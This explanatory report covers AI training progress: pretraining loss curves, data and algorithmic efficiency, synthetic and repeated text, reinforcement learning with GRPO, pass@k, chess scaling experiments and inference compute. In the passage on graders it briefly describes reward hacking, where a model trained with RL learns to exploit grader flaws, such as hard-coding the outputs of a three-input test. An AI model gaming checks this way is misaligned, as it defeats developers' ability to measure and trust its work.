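OpenAI also acknowledges that the held-out code set is small. This makes each loss less certain, and only a few of the 13 models came out after February 2026, so one or two unusual results could change the slope considerably.

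The philosopher Toby Ord, who studies trends in AI scaling, suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. One of his objections, which Ivanov takes up, is that OpenAI measured loss on code. Developers have emphasized code more in recent training, so a new model could predict code much better without predicting text in general any better. The steep part of the curve would then partly reflect a change in OpenAI's training data.

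Ivanov measured the loss of the open-weight models on web text, code and miscellaneous documents, all written after the models' training data ended. The three sets of results were closely correlated, and using one instead of another hardly changed the estimate. That makes Ord's objection less worrying, though OpenAI could have shifted its training towards code more sharply than the open-weight developers did. Mowshowitz doubts that the curve's shape is an artefact but accepts that it could be. OpenAI could largely settle the matter by publishing the same models' losses on ordinary text, measured per character instead of per token.

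### A lower loss without more compute

None of these figures shows how much compute OpenAI used. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Without that information, no one can tell whether Epoch AI's prediction about GPT-6 came true. The prediction that pretraining would start to improve again was right, but the improvement could have come from larger runs, better methods or both.

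Better methods and data change the constants in the scaling law. A developer with a smaller A or B reaches a given loss with fewer parameters or tokens, and so with fewer FLOP. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) found, in small experiments covering 2019 to 2025, that better data cut the compute needed for a given performance 12-fold and better model recipes cut it 3.7-fold.

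It's also hard to estimate how much extra compute would match the fall in OpenAI's loss, because nobody knows the floor, E, for OpenAI's code. Suppose the loss falls by 0.1 and the refitted exponents apply. If the loss above the floor goes from 0.3 to 0.2, the improvement is equivalent to about ten times the compute. If it goes from 0.2 to 0.1, the improvement is equivalent to nearly 50 times the compute. According to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), Pachocki lists the unknown floor among the problems with using loss as a measure.

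How much leverage a government gets from controlling pretraining compute depends on how long the other stages can make up for a lack of it. OpenAI went almost three years with little improvement in loss and still produced some of the world's best models, so a cap on the size of training runs in 2023 might have had little effect by 2025. Epoch AI and McGrew thought that such a period had to end, because post-training would become as expensive as pretraining. Larsen and colleagues are less sure, and find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then find ways around a limit on pretraining.

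## Training data and more efficient training methods

Better data and better training methods let a developer improve its models without more chips. If a new method triples algorithmic efficiency, a developer that needed 3 × 10^24 FLOP to reach a certain loss now needs only 10^24 FLOP. It can use less compute, or it can use the full 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train a better model. If the gain is the same at every scale, the better model matches what the old method would have achieved with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which researchers call the model's effective compute.

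Estimates of how fast efficiency improves vary widely. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) compared 231 models and estimated a roughly threefold gain per year, which became the standard figure. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold per year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, but this includes gains in post-training. At tenfold per year, DeepSeek-V3 would have been about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. The two designs do not look different enough to explain a gain that large. Epoch AI thinks much of the improvement came from better data, and that some methods help more as training runs get larger.

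### Data compared with model design

Patel and Han tested the role of data directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one open training recipe (a model design with its training settings) and one public text dataset. The oldest recipe was GPT-2's, and the oldest dataset was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest recipe was OLMo-2's, and the newest dataset was UltraFineWeb, which contains pages that a trained classifier picked as useful from broad web scrapes.

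Losses are hard to compare between models trained on different text, so Patel and Han used a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice. They then looked for the least compute a newer recipe or dataset needed to match the older one's score. For runs of 10^19 FLOP, they found gains of 12.0-fold from data and 3.7-fold from recipes.

They also trained a model with each of the 49 pairings of recipe and data, at about 3 × 10^18 FLOP. The sum of one effect for the recipe and one for the data explained 88% of the variance in scores, so neither kind of improvement depends much on the other. But the compute savings don't simply multiply. When Patel and Han changed both together, they measured a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or 15-fold over six years, which is well below the 44-fold product of the separate savings (12.0 and 3.7).

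Patel and Han are cautious about applying their results to frontier models. Their largest runs used about a millionth of the compute that went into DeepSeek's V4 Pro, and careful data selection helps small models most because they have little capacity to spare for useless text. The results also depend on the choice of tests. The Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did much worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because the benchmarks consist of ordinary English prose. Patel and Han also think that work on model design was valuable mainly because it made larger runs possible, by keeping training stable and memory use manageable, and an experiment at a small, fixed size cannot measure that benefit.

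A rough calculation in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also gives data the largest share. It starts from nanochat, a recent small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. The post suggests

6 × 5 × 2.5 × 8 = 600,

for cheaper hardware, better learning algorithms, better-optimised software and better data. These factors are guesses, chosen to show that the total is plausible.

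### Gains that grow with the size of the run

The evidence that some methods help more at larger scale comes mainly from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025). They removed improvements one at a time from a small Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Most had increased training efficiency by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch from the older LSTM design, increased it by a factor of 7.9, while multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7. Both figures are far below the 22,000-fold gain that Epoch AI's 2024 work implied for 2012 to 2023.

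Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers at several sizes and found that the gap between them widened. According to Epoch AI, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extended to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for 2023, the results give a total gain of about

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 = 3,400.

The switch to Transformers accounts for the factor of 352. DeepMind's Chinchilla work, which corrected the balance between model size and data, accounts for the 3.7, and everything else contributes a factor of 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, Transformers and the Chinchilla correction make up 88% of the total.

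If a method's efficiency gain doubled with every tenfold increase in compute, a gain of 2x at 10^20 FLOP would become 16x at 10^23. Developers' measured efficiency would keep rising as they built larger models, even if nobody invented anything new. A developer that stayed at 10^20 FLOP would see no further gain.

The extrapolation is long because the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues also took the effect of better data from other papers instead of testing it. Epoch AI thinks data and scale both matter, and points out that capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

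If most efficiency gains do need scale, a limit on compute would slow algorithmic progress as well, as Gundlach and colleagues point out. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the extreme case with

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better methods add nothing until the developer gets more chips. But the same paper suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because large runs were what they were planning. Under a cap, they might look for methods that work at a fixed size, and might find them.

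### Magic's recipe

Magic, a small company that builds coding models, had reason to look for more efficient training methods because it lacked the chips to match larger rivals. Its paper *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (September 2026) reported a recipe more than ten times as efficient as those of the leading open-weight base models, which have been through pretraining only. Magic trained its own models at several sizes, using up to 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and fitted a curve to their losses to estimate how much compute it would need to match each open model.

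For the tests, Magic used its own code, code bought from other start-ups, recent research papers with few citations, and worked solutions to private mathematics problems. The last three columns show how many times more compute each open model used than Magic's recipe would need.

| Open model | Training FLOP | Private code | Research papers | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.7 × 10^24 | 48 | 45 | 127 |
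| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 2.5 × 10^24 | 29 | 24 | 72 |
| Kimi K2 | 2.9 × 10^24 | 31 | 41 | 58 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 6.6 × 10^24 | 47 | 35 | 15 |

Magic is reporting on its own method and has not published the recipe. It credits tens of changes to model design, training and data, but does not say how much each contributed. It chose its data mainly for coding and AI research, while the other developers wanted models with broader knowledge. That focus probably explains part of its advantage on code and papers.

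Another part of Magic's advantage over V4 Pro may come from DeepSeek's aim of making a model that is cheaper to run. V4 Pro uses about 49 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, far more than the Chinchilla formula recommends for a model of this size. By the refitted formula, a larger model could have reached the same loss with a third of the training compute, but it would have cost more to run. The formula describes a simpler type of model, so this estimate is rough. If Magic's models are closer to the recommended balance of model size and data, DeepSeek's choice accounts for about a factor of three of Magic's advantage, which would still leave a factor of 16 on code.

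The table also omits the newest open models. Magic estimates that Kimi K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient as K2, which would reduce Magic's lead on private code from 31-fold to about 12-fold. How Magic's model compares with the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google is unknown, because outsiders can't measure the loss of those companies' base models.

Even after these deductions, the result suggests that large gains are possible with no more compute than the open developers already use. It is weaker evidence about what a developer can find with very little compute, because Magic's largest run used nearly three times as much compute as Chinchilla, and Magic, too, found that gains in tiny models often don't carry over to larger ones.

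### How much text there is

Developers cannot keep improving data selection indefinitely if the supply of text runs out. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data* forecast with 80% confidence that developers would fully use the stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) cites an estimate that 200 to 500 trillion tokens of text are available on the internet. DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens are 7% to 17% of that.

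Web text grows by only 3% a year, while pretraining compute grows fourfold, according to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025). If developers split that growth in compute equally between model size and training data, each would double every year. A developer that started with 33 trillion tokens in 2026 would then need 200 trillion in less than three years and 500 trillion in about four.

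The supply of good text is much smaller than these totals. *InfoLaw* (2026) reduced 15 trillion English tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, to 3.7 trillion by removing duplicates. DCLM-Baseline, a heavily filtered public dataset, has 3.8 trillion tokens.

How strict a filter should be depends on the compute available. Mohri and colleagues took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, made five filtered versions, and trained models of many sizes on each. The filtered versions gave better results when compute was limited, but the unfiltered text gave better results than all five when the model was large enough and trained for long enough. Large models improved even when they added web pages with the words in random order. They predict that using no filter will become the best choice for the full archive of 240 trillion tokens at about 10^30 FLOP, some 2,000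 times the largest pretraining run they cite. Filters will therefore remain useful for years, but more of the text becomes usable as compute budgets grow.

### Repeated and synthetic text

Developers can also train on the same text more than once. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), earlier experiments found that up to four passes over the data are almost as good as new text, after which the gains fall quickly. Developers already repeat their best material. The data table in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists two to six passes over various public Nvidia datasets.

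Too many passes over the same text make a model memorise it and predict new text less well. Kim and colleagues studied this problem using only 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on compute. They got much better results with far stronger weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero and discourages memorisation, and by averaging the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimate that this combination needs 5.17 times less data than the standard method. Running several models takes a lot of compute, but a single model trained to imitate eight of them kept 83% of the benefit.

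Synthetic text can add variety that plain repetition lacks. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. At larger data budgets, models trained on one-third rephrased web pages and two-thirds original pages reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on original pages alone. Training on rephrased pages alone was no faster, and text written from scratch in the style of textbooks was worse. Some researchers fear "model collapse", a loss of quality and diversity when models learn from other models' text. Kang and colleagues found no sign of it with rephrased pages but some signs with textbook-style text.

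Rephrasing can also make low-quality text useful for training. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), replacing half of a high-quality dataset with rephrased low-quality pages raised the average benchmark score by 1.17 points.

Estimates vary on how far synthetic text can stretch a fixed supply of real text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, found that adding 32 rephrased versions of each document was equivalent to having 1.48 times as much real data, and that more versions would add little. Inserting generated explanations into the original documents raised the figure to 1.80. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports a larger gain, with its synthetic text worth 3.4 to 3.7 times as many tokens as plain repetition.

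All these experiments used small models, and Kang and colleagues found that larger models tolerate less synthetic text. In their 2026 experiments, Kim and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write the new text. That model had been trained on far more than the 200 million tokens in the experiment, so some of the gain may come from its knowledge. A frontier developer couldn't get that part of the gain, because it has no stronger model of its own to learn from, though Kim and colleagues give reasons to think the Llama model's knowledge isn't the whole explanation.

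### Whether the supply of text limits models in 2026

No one outside the leading companies knows how much distinct text they use. Losses at OpenAI and Anthropic fell in 2026, which suggests that a shortage of data has not stopped their progress. However, both companies measured loss on code, and developers can create new code and test whether it works.

Open developers could adjust to a shortage of text by training larger models. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, a model with 3.5 times as many active parameters as V4 Pro could reach the same loss with about 3 trillion tokens, less than a tenth of V4 Pro's training text. It would cost about 3.5 times as much to run. A shortage would therefore raise the cost of running models before it firmly limited their quality. Specialised material such as code and mathematics is probably scarcer, because developers already repeat it in training, but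 they might repeat their best text even if other text were plentiful.

Patel and Han see no particular reason to expect synthetic data to fail, but they did not test this. If it does fail, they expect progress in pretraining to stall, because there is a limit to how much developers can improve a fixed set of data.

### How long a lead in methods lasts

Some of the best training data is free to any developer with the chips to use it. *Motif 3* (2026) took about 70% of its 12.5 trillion training tokens from Nvidia's public collection, which avoided repeating Nvidia's work of collecting and filtering the text. Magic, by contrast, keeps its training recipe secret.

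Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate shared progress from what individual companies know. They analyzed the scores of 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. Shared progress made training 7.5 times as efficient between the first and last parts of that period, or about 3.5-fold a year. Efficiency also differed widely between companies, with DeepSeek 2.3 times as efficient as small developers and Microsoft 60 times as efficient. Much of Microsoft's advantage may come from its Phi models, which were trained on synthetic textbooks.

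Such an advantage does not necessarily put a company at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the performance of the best models to training compute. That share is probably too high, because their formula assumes that a better method helps models of every size equally. Any gain that grows with scale therefore counts as a gain from compute. Their data also end before most of the growth in reinforcement learning.

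These rates allow a rough estimate of how long a secret would protect its owner. If a company is g times as efficient as its rivals and then stands still, while they improve r-fold a year without learning its methods, its lead lasts

log g / log r years.

A tenfold lead would last one year at Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold annual progress, 22 months at the 3.5-fold rate that Mertens and colleagues measured, and five years at the 1.57-fold rate in Patel and Han's experiments. A departing employee or a detailed paper could end it much sooner. Greater secrecy would slow rivals, but *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that they would still catch up eventually if some progress remained shared.

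A leaked method also helps some rivals more than others. With the hypothetical method whose gain doubles for every tenfold increase in compute, a rival that can use 10^23 FLOP would get the full factor of 16, while one limited to 10^21 would get a factor of 4. A lead built on such methods therefore lasts longest against developers that are short of chips.

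## Reinforcement learning after pretraining

According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's pretraining loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and almost all its progress came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer. Developers use reinforcement learning (RL) to teach models to do this, so reasoning models' higher scores come partly from the training and partly from the longer output.

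### One training step

Suppose a model that has finished pretraining and learned to follow instructions has to work out how many positive whole numbers divide 360 exactly. The answer is 24. The model writes four separate solutions, which differ because it picks each token at random according to its own probabilities. Say they end in 24, 18, 12 and 20. The grader, a short program, compares each final number with the known answer and gives the first attempt a reward of 1 and the others 0.

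The training program then has to decide how strongly to reinforce each attempt. A widely used method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek published in 2024. It compares each reward with the average of the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / sd(r).

Here r_i is the reward for attempt i, sd is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and A_i is the attempt's "advantage". In the example, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so

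A_1 = 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73

A_2 = A_3 = A_4 = −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.

The program makes every token of the first attempt more likely and every token of the other three somewhat less likely. GRPO limits how far one update can move these probabilities, because a handful of attempts is noisy evidence. The program does this for many problems at once, then collects new attempts from the updated model and repeats the process for hundreds or thousands of steps.

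If three attempts had succeeded and one had failed, each success would have had an advantage of only +0.58 and the failure −1.73. A rare success therefore changes the model more than a routine one. If all four had succeeded or all four had failed, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the problem.

Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem. If the model succeeds more often when it checks its intermediate results, it will learn to check them more often. This is one reason answers tend to get longer during RL.

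The method gets little information from each attempt. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit, even if the attempt runs to 10,000 tokens. The same advantage applies to every token, so RL also reinforces any mistakes in a successful attempt. For a model with N parameters, generating a token takes about 2N FLOP and training on it takes another 6N. Sixteen attempts of 10,000 tokens each therefore take about as much compute as pretraining on 213,000 tokens, and pretraining gets an error signal from every token. The difference is even larger in chip-hours, because chips spend much of their time waiting for memory when they generate text.

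### What tasks and graders must supply

RL needs tasks that the model sometimes solves and sometimes doesn't. If the model succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of G attempts contains both a success and a failure is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

If the model attempts each problem 16 times, a problem that it solves one time in ten gives a useful comparison between successes and failures 81% of the time. For a problem that it solves or fails only one time in a thousand, the figure is 1.6%. As the model improves, old tasks become too easy, so developers need a steady supply of harder ones.

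Each task also needs a grader. A program can compare final answers in mathematics and run tests on code. An agent that repairs software needs a working copy of the software, the tools to change it, and a way to check the result. Essays, legal advice and research plans have no such check. Developers can ask people to grade these, which is slow, or have another model grade them against written criteria, which is less reliable.

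During RL, a model can learn to exploit any mistake in the grader. If a test tries a function on only three inputs, a program that stores the three expected outputs passes. Over millions of attempts, a model is likely to find such a shortcut, and RL will reinforce it.

RL should therefore help most in programming and mathematics. This fits Epoch AI's finding that progress sped up in those fields but not on WeirdML. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which is too little to rule out a modest acceleration.

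### GPT-4o, o3 and models with a shared base

The best-known evidence for the power of RL comes from OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the ECI. On the standard index, Epoch AI gives GPT-4o 128.8 and o3 147.1. That gap is 18 points rather than 22, but still far larger than the uncertainty in either score. OpenAI released the models eleven months apart, and at the pace of earlier models, an 18-point gain would have taken about three years.

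The model between them, o1, had the same loss as GPT-4o and scored 142.5 on Anthropic's index, according to oaoage. Most of the gain therefore came with o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model. Ordinary updates to GPT-4o added only about half a point to its ECI score between May and November 2024.

Lorica credits RL with much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3. That is plausible, but comparing the two models can't establish it. Their equal losses on OpenAI's code don't prove that they share a pretrained base, and o3 also wrote much longer answers. Without RL, o3 would have made poor use of the extra text, but it would also have benefited much less from RL if it had been limited to short answers. Toby Ord has tried to separate the two effects and attributes most of the gain to longer answers.

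DeepSeek's models from the same period make a cleaner comparison, because the company built four of them on one pretrained model. These are their scores on Epoch AI's index:

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 133.1 | 128.6–135.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 137.3–140.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3, updated | March 2025 | 137.1 | 134.0–138.7 |
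| DeepSeek-R1, updated | May 2025 | 142.0 | 140.0–143.4 |

Post-training added about nine points in five months, with no new pretraining. The updated V3 isn't a reasoning model, but it scored four points higher than the original V3, which suggests that better post-training helps even without a long chain of reasoning. This evidence is weak because the intervals overlap and the updated model's answers may also have become longer.

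### The frontier before and after reasoning models

The best ECI scores across the industry have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning, according to Epoch AI. For each group, Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the scores of models that set a new record within the group when they came out. The data run to September 2026 and include 13 record-setting reasoning models and 10 without reasoning, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5.

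The reasoning line also started almost five points above the old line in September 2024, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate. Even OpenAI's small o1-mini came within a point of GPT-4.5, a far larger model that OpenAI released five months later. If the old line had continued to June 2026, the best score would have been about 144 instead of 162.

That 18-point gap does not measure what RL added. Without reasoning models, developers would have spent the chips and researchers' time on something else, perhaps larger pretraining runs. Epoch AI also points out in its earlier report that developers used more RL, models began to write out their reasoning, and compute per answer grew, all within a few months of one another.

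The date of the break is also uncertain. Epoch AI tested eight kinds of curve by fitting each to early data and checking how well it predicted later scores. Two separate lines did best overall, but several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well. Ten of the 13 record-setting reasoning models are OpenAI's, which fits nostalgebraist's point that Anthropic's speed-up came later. If large-scale RL caused both changes, its effect depends on when each developer learned to use it well.

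### How gains grow with RL compute

When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it said that more compute improved performance in RL, as it had in pretraining. It had increased both training compute and the amount of reasoning per answer by another factor of ten and still saw clear gains. Between o1 and o3, the score rose by 6.5 points on Anthropic's index and by 4.4 on Epoch AI's. If OpenAI was comparing o3 with o1, the two tenfold increases and four months of other improvements together produced about four to six months of progress at the frontier's recent pace.

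Khatri and colleagues (2025) tried to make such gains predictable. They described a model's performance during RL with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

R₀ is the score before RL, and R_max is the ceiling the score would approach with unlimited RL compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60% and reaches the halfway point at 10,000 chip-hours, with B = 1. Its score is 24% at 1,000 chip-hours, 40% at 10,000, 56% at 100,000 and just under 60% at a million. The first two tenfold increases add 16 points each, and the third adds 3.

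A better RL method can raise the model's performance ceiling or let the model approach it with less compute. Khatri and colleagues found that many common design choices mainly affect how fast the model improves, while a few change the ceiling. They also predicted the result of a 100,000 chip-hour run from its early part. Developers can therefore compare methods in small runs before starting a large one.

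Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* that the ceiling is hard to estimate from a short run. The early part of the curve looks much the same whether the ceiling is 60% or 80%. The middle part is close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so each tenfold increase in RL compute improves performance by about the same amount.

A straight line of this kind would explain why progress from RL could be rapid for a time and then slow down. In 2025, by the estimate mentioned earlier, developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months, or by three factors of ten a year. They could do this because they had started from a very small amount. Once RL takes a large share of the budget, it can grow only as fast as total training compute, which has grown fivefold a year, or by 0.7 of a factor of ten. If each factor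 of ten adds the same number of points, gains from additional RL compute would then come about four times more slowly. The ECI frontier did not slow down in this way before mid-2026. Perhaps RL still had room to grow, or better methods and stronger pretrained models made up the difference.

### Splitting compute between pretraining and RL

A developer with a fixed budget has to decide how much to spend on each stage. Testing many splits on frontier models would cost far too much, so Shen and colleagues used chess. Small models can learn to play it reasonably well, and a program can check every move.

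Shen and colleagues pretrained models with between 5 million and 1 billion parameters on moves from human games on the chess website Lichess, using up to 52 billion tokens. They then used supervised fine-tuning, training the models on worked examples in which the "reasoning" was a set of possible continuations of the game, written in moves instead of words. Finally, they applied GRPO, a reinforcement learning (RL) algorithm, to chess puzzles, giving a reward of 1 only if the model found every move of the solution. This last stage used models of four sizes and 36 combinations of pretraining and RL.

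The results fit a joint law:

score = f(L) + g(N, T) × log₁₀(C / C_ref).

C is the RL compute, and C_ref is a reference amount that Shen and colleagues set at 10^20 FLOP. The first term, f(L), is the score at C_ref and depends on the pretraining loss L. The second term contains the slope g, the number of points each tenfold increase in RL compute adds. The slope rises mainly with the number of pretraining tokens, T, and more weakly with the number of parameters, N.

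As a hypothetical example, suppose one pretrained model scores 50% at the reference amount of RL and gains 8 points for each tenfold increase in RL compute, while a weaker one scores 35% and gains 5 points. With a hundredth of the reference compute, they score 34% and 25%, a gap of 9 points. At the reference amount, the gap is 15 points. Pretraining and RL are complements in this example because the better pretrained model gains more from each tenfold increase in RL compute.

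For the model with 20 million parameters, the share of compute that went to RL in the best recipes rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. Extra RL could not make up for weak pretraining when compute was scarce, but as the budget grew, further pretraining helped less and RL became the better use of compute. Shen and colleagues then used the law to simulate hundreds of ways to split the compute at each of 260 budgets. In the best recipes, the RL share rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. The best balance between model size and pretraining tokens stayed close to what the Chinchilla formula recommends.

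By this standard, developers that spent 100 times as much on pretraining as on post-training in early 2024 were using far too little RL. But 28% is not a reliable target for a frontier model, because the largest simulated budget was 10^21 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of a 10^26 run, and the actual runs were smaller still. Shen and colleagues describe the slope as a local trend, which breaks down when a model starts to solve nearly all the test puzzles. Their law is also stated in FLOP, and RL uses chips less efficiently than pretraining, so the best split of money or time could be quite different.

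Chess also differs from the work that companies want from AI. Each puzzle has a single correct solution and can be graded perfectly, whereas a developer training a model for that work may run short of good tasks long before it runs short of chips. Chess has a small, fixed set of rules and requires no knowledge of the rest of the world. If broad knowledge matters more in other fields, the best share for pretraining could be higher there.

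### New ability or better use of existing ability

Researchers disagree about whether RL gives a model new skills or makes it use skills from pretraining more reliably. If RL only does the latter, pretraining limits what RL can achieve.

Yue and colleagues (2025) gave base models and their RL-trained versions many attempts at each problem and measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models matched or beat them when k was large. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL mostly sharpens reasoning that the base model already tends to produce, whereas distillation from a stronger model can add new reasoning.

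An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen:

| | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average, one attempt | Average, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 2% | 16% | almost 100% |
| After RL | 95% | 0% | 47.5% | 50% |

RL has made the model three times as good on a single attempt. But it has also removed a rare but correct approach to problem B that the base model would almost certainly have found within 256 attempts.

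The result is solid evidence against the idea that RL, as researchers commonly used it in 2025, greatly extended the range of problems a model could ever solve. Its practical importance is less clear. Some successes in hundreds of attempts may be lucky guesses, particularly when the answer is a small whole number. A correct answer that turns up once in 256 attempts is also of little use without a way to recognise it, such as an automatic checker, and even then finding it takes a lot of compute.

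Reliability matters even more in long tasks. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and every one has to be right. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task about once in 200 attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds 61% of the time. RL that only made each step more reliable, without teaching the model new kinds of steps, would still turn a model that almost always fails the task into one that usually completes it. This may partly explain why time horizons have grown so quickly.

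Other experiments from 2025 found that RL could do more than sharpen existing skills. Yuan and colleagues showed that it could teach a model to combine skills from pretraining into new ones. Sun and colleagues found that on some problems, models made almost no progress for a long time and then improved suddenly, while on others RL failed completely.

Shen and colleagues could examine more closely whether RL only sharpens a model's existing preferences, because a chess position has a limited number of legal moves. They measured how likely a model was to choose each move before and after RL, averaging over 128 chains of reasoning per puzzle. If RL only sharpened preferences, raising all the old probabilities to the same power should produce the new ones. This rule fitted only moderately well, and the best power varied a lot from position to position.

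On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three choices, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already preferred. These opposite effects explain why RL improved the larger models' single-attempt scores but barely raised their 16-attempt scores, and sometimes slightly lowered them. More pretraining was often the better way to raise the 16-attempt score.

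The rise of unlikely moves on hard puzzles doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues' findings. A move with a 4% probability turns up at least once in 16 attempts 48% of the time, so by the pass@k test the model could already find it. RL had to start from something the model occasionally did. But RL can build on its earlier gains, because each round of attempts comes from the changed model. A line of reasoning that was once too rare to appear in training can become common enough for RL to reinforce. How far this can go probably depends on the length of the run and whether the tasks get harder in small steps.

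RL had limits even in chess. The models learned to consider more alternatives and propose better moves, but they looked hardly any further ahead than before. They still had trouble finding continuations that required more than five moves.

### How far strong RL depends on strong pretraining

RL doesn't need pretraining in principle. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself and became stronger than AlphaGo, an earlier system that had started from human games. A game has a limited number of legal moves and always produces a result, so even a random player sometimes wins. But a language model with random parameters and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would write a particular ten-token answer about once in 10^50 attempts. It would practically never receive a reward to learn from, so pretraining first has to make correct answers likely enough that the model sometimes produces them.

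Beyond that minimum, the results of RL in the chess experiments depended strongly on pretraining. RL on a barely pretrained model gave limited gains. At the largest reference amount of RL compute, models ranked almost identically by pretraining loss and by final score (a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.93 at the smallest). More RL therefore did not let the weaker models catch up. Pretraining loss predicted scores after extensive RL better than it predicted scores before any RL.

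Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a small test with ordinary text. They pretrained a model of 1 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical, and saved 14 versions during training. They fine-tuned each version, then trained it with RL on about 25,000 mathematics problems. Versions with more pretraining scored higher after the same amount of RL and also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL. But all 14 had the same number of parameters, and loss fell as the number of tokens rose, so the test can't show whether the benefit came from lower loss or from having seen more mathematics.

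OpenAI gained about 20 points between GPT-4o and o3 without lowering its pretraining loss. GPT-4o's loss was already low, and OpenAI had hardly used this kind of RL before. A company in that position can gain a lot from RL without improving its pretraining, so the comparison doesn't show that pretraining is unimportant. The gains should shrink as RL approaches the ceiling for that pretrained model, and better pretraining is then the way to raise the ceiling. In the smallest chess model that went through RL, the only one with enough data to estimate a ceiling, lower pretraining loss went with a higher ceiling.

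OpenAI relied mainly on post-training for well over a year after o1, and the open-weight models that Ivanov studied also kept improving at a constant loss, though more slowly. So RL can replace further pretraining for a while, at least in fields with good graders, but it works best when the underlying model keeps improving too.

OpenAI's newer models have much lower loss, so they are a test of this at full scale. If the chess law applies to them, they should score higher after the same amount of RL and gain more from each further increase in RL. Capability has risen only modestly so far, which suggests that lower loss helps less at the frontier than in chess, unless much of the benefit is still to come.

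## Computing power spent at the time of use

Reinforcement learning teaches a model to make good use of long answers, but producing them takes extra computing power every time the model runs. The operator can also let a finished model attempt a problem many times, search through partial solutions, or work for hours with other programs. All of these methods can improve the model's results without changing its parameters.

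### Ways to spend compute on a problem

The simplest way is to let the model write more before it answers. Each new token depends on everything written so far, so the model can use its own text as scratch paper. It can record intermediate results, notice a contradiction and start again. The cost grows faster than the length of the text. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, give the approximate cost of a token as

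FLOP = 2N + 2 × layers × width × context.

The arithmetic needed to write each token has two parts. The first depends on the number of parameters, and the second grows with the number of tokens so far. For a model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and an internal signal of width 8,192, the second part overtakes the first at about 107,000 tokens. Writing a million tokens therefore takes about 5,700 times as much arithmetic as writing a thousand, although many newer designs need less.

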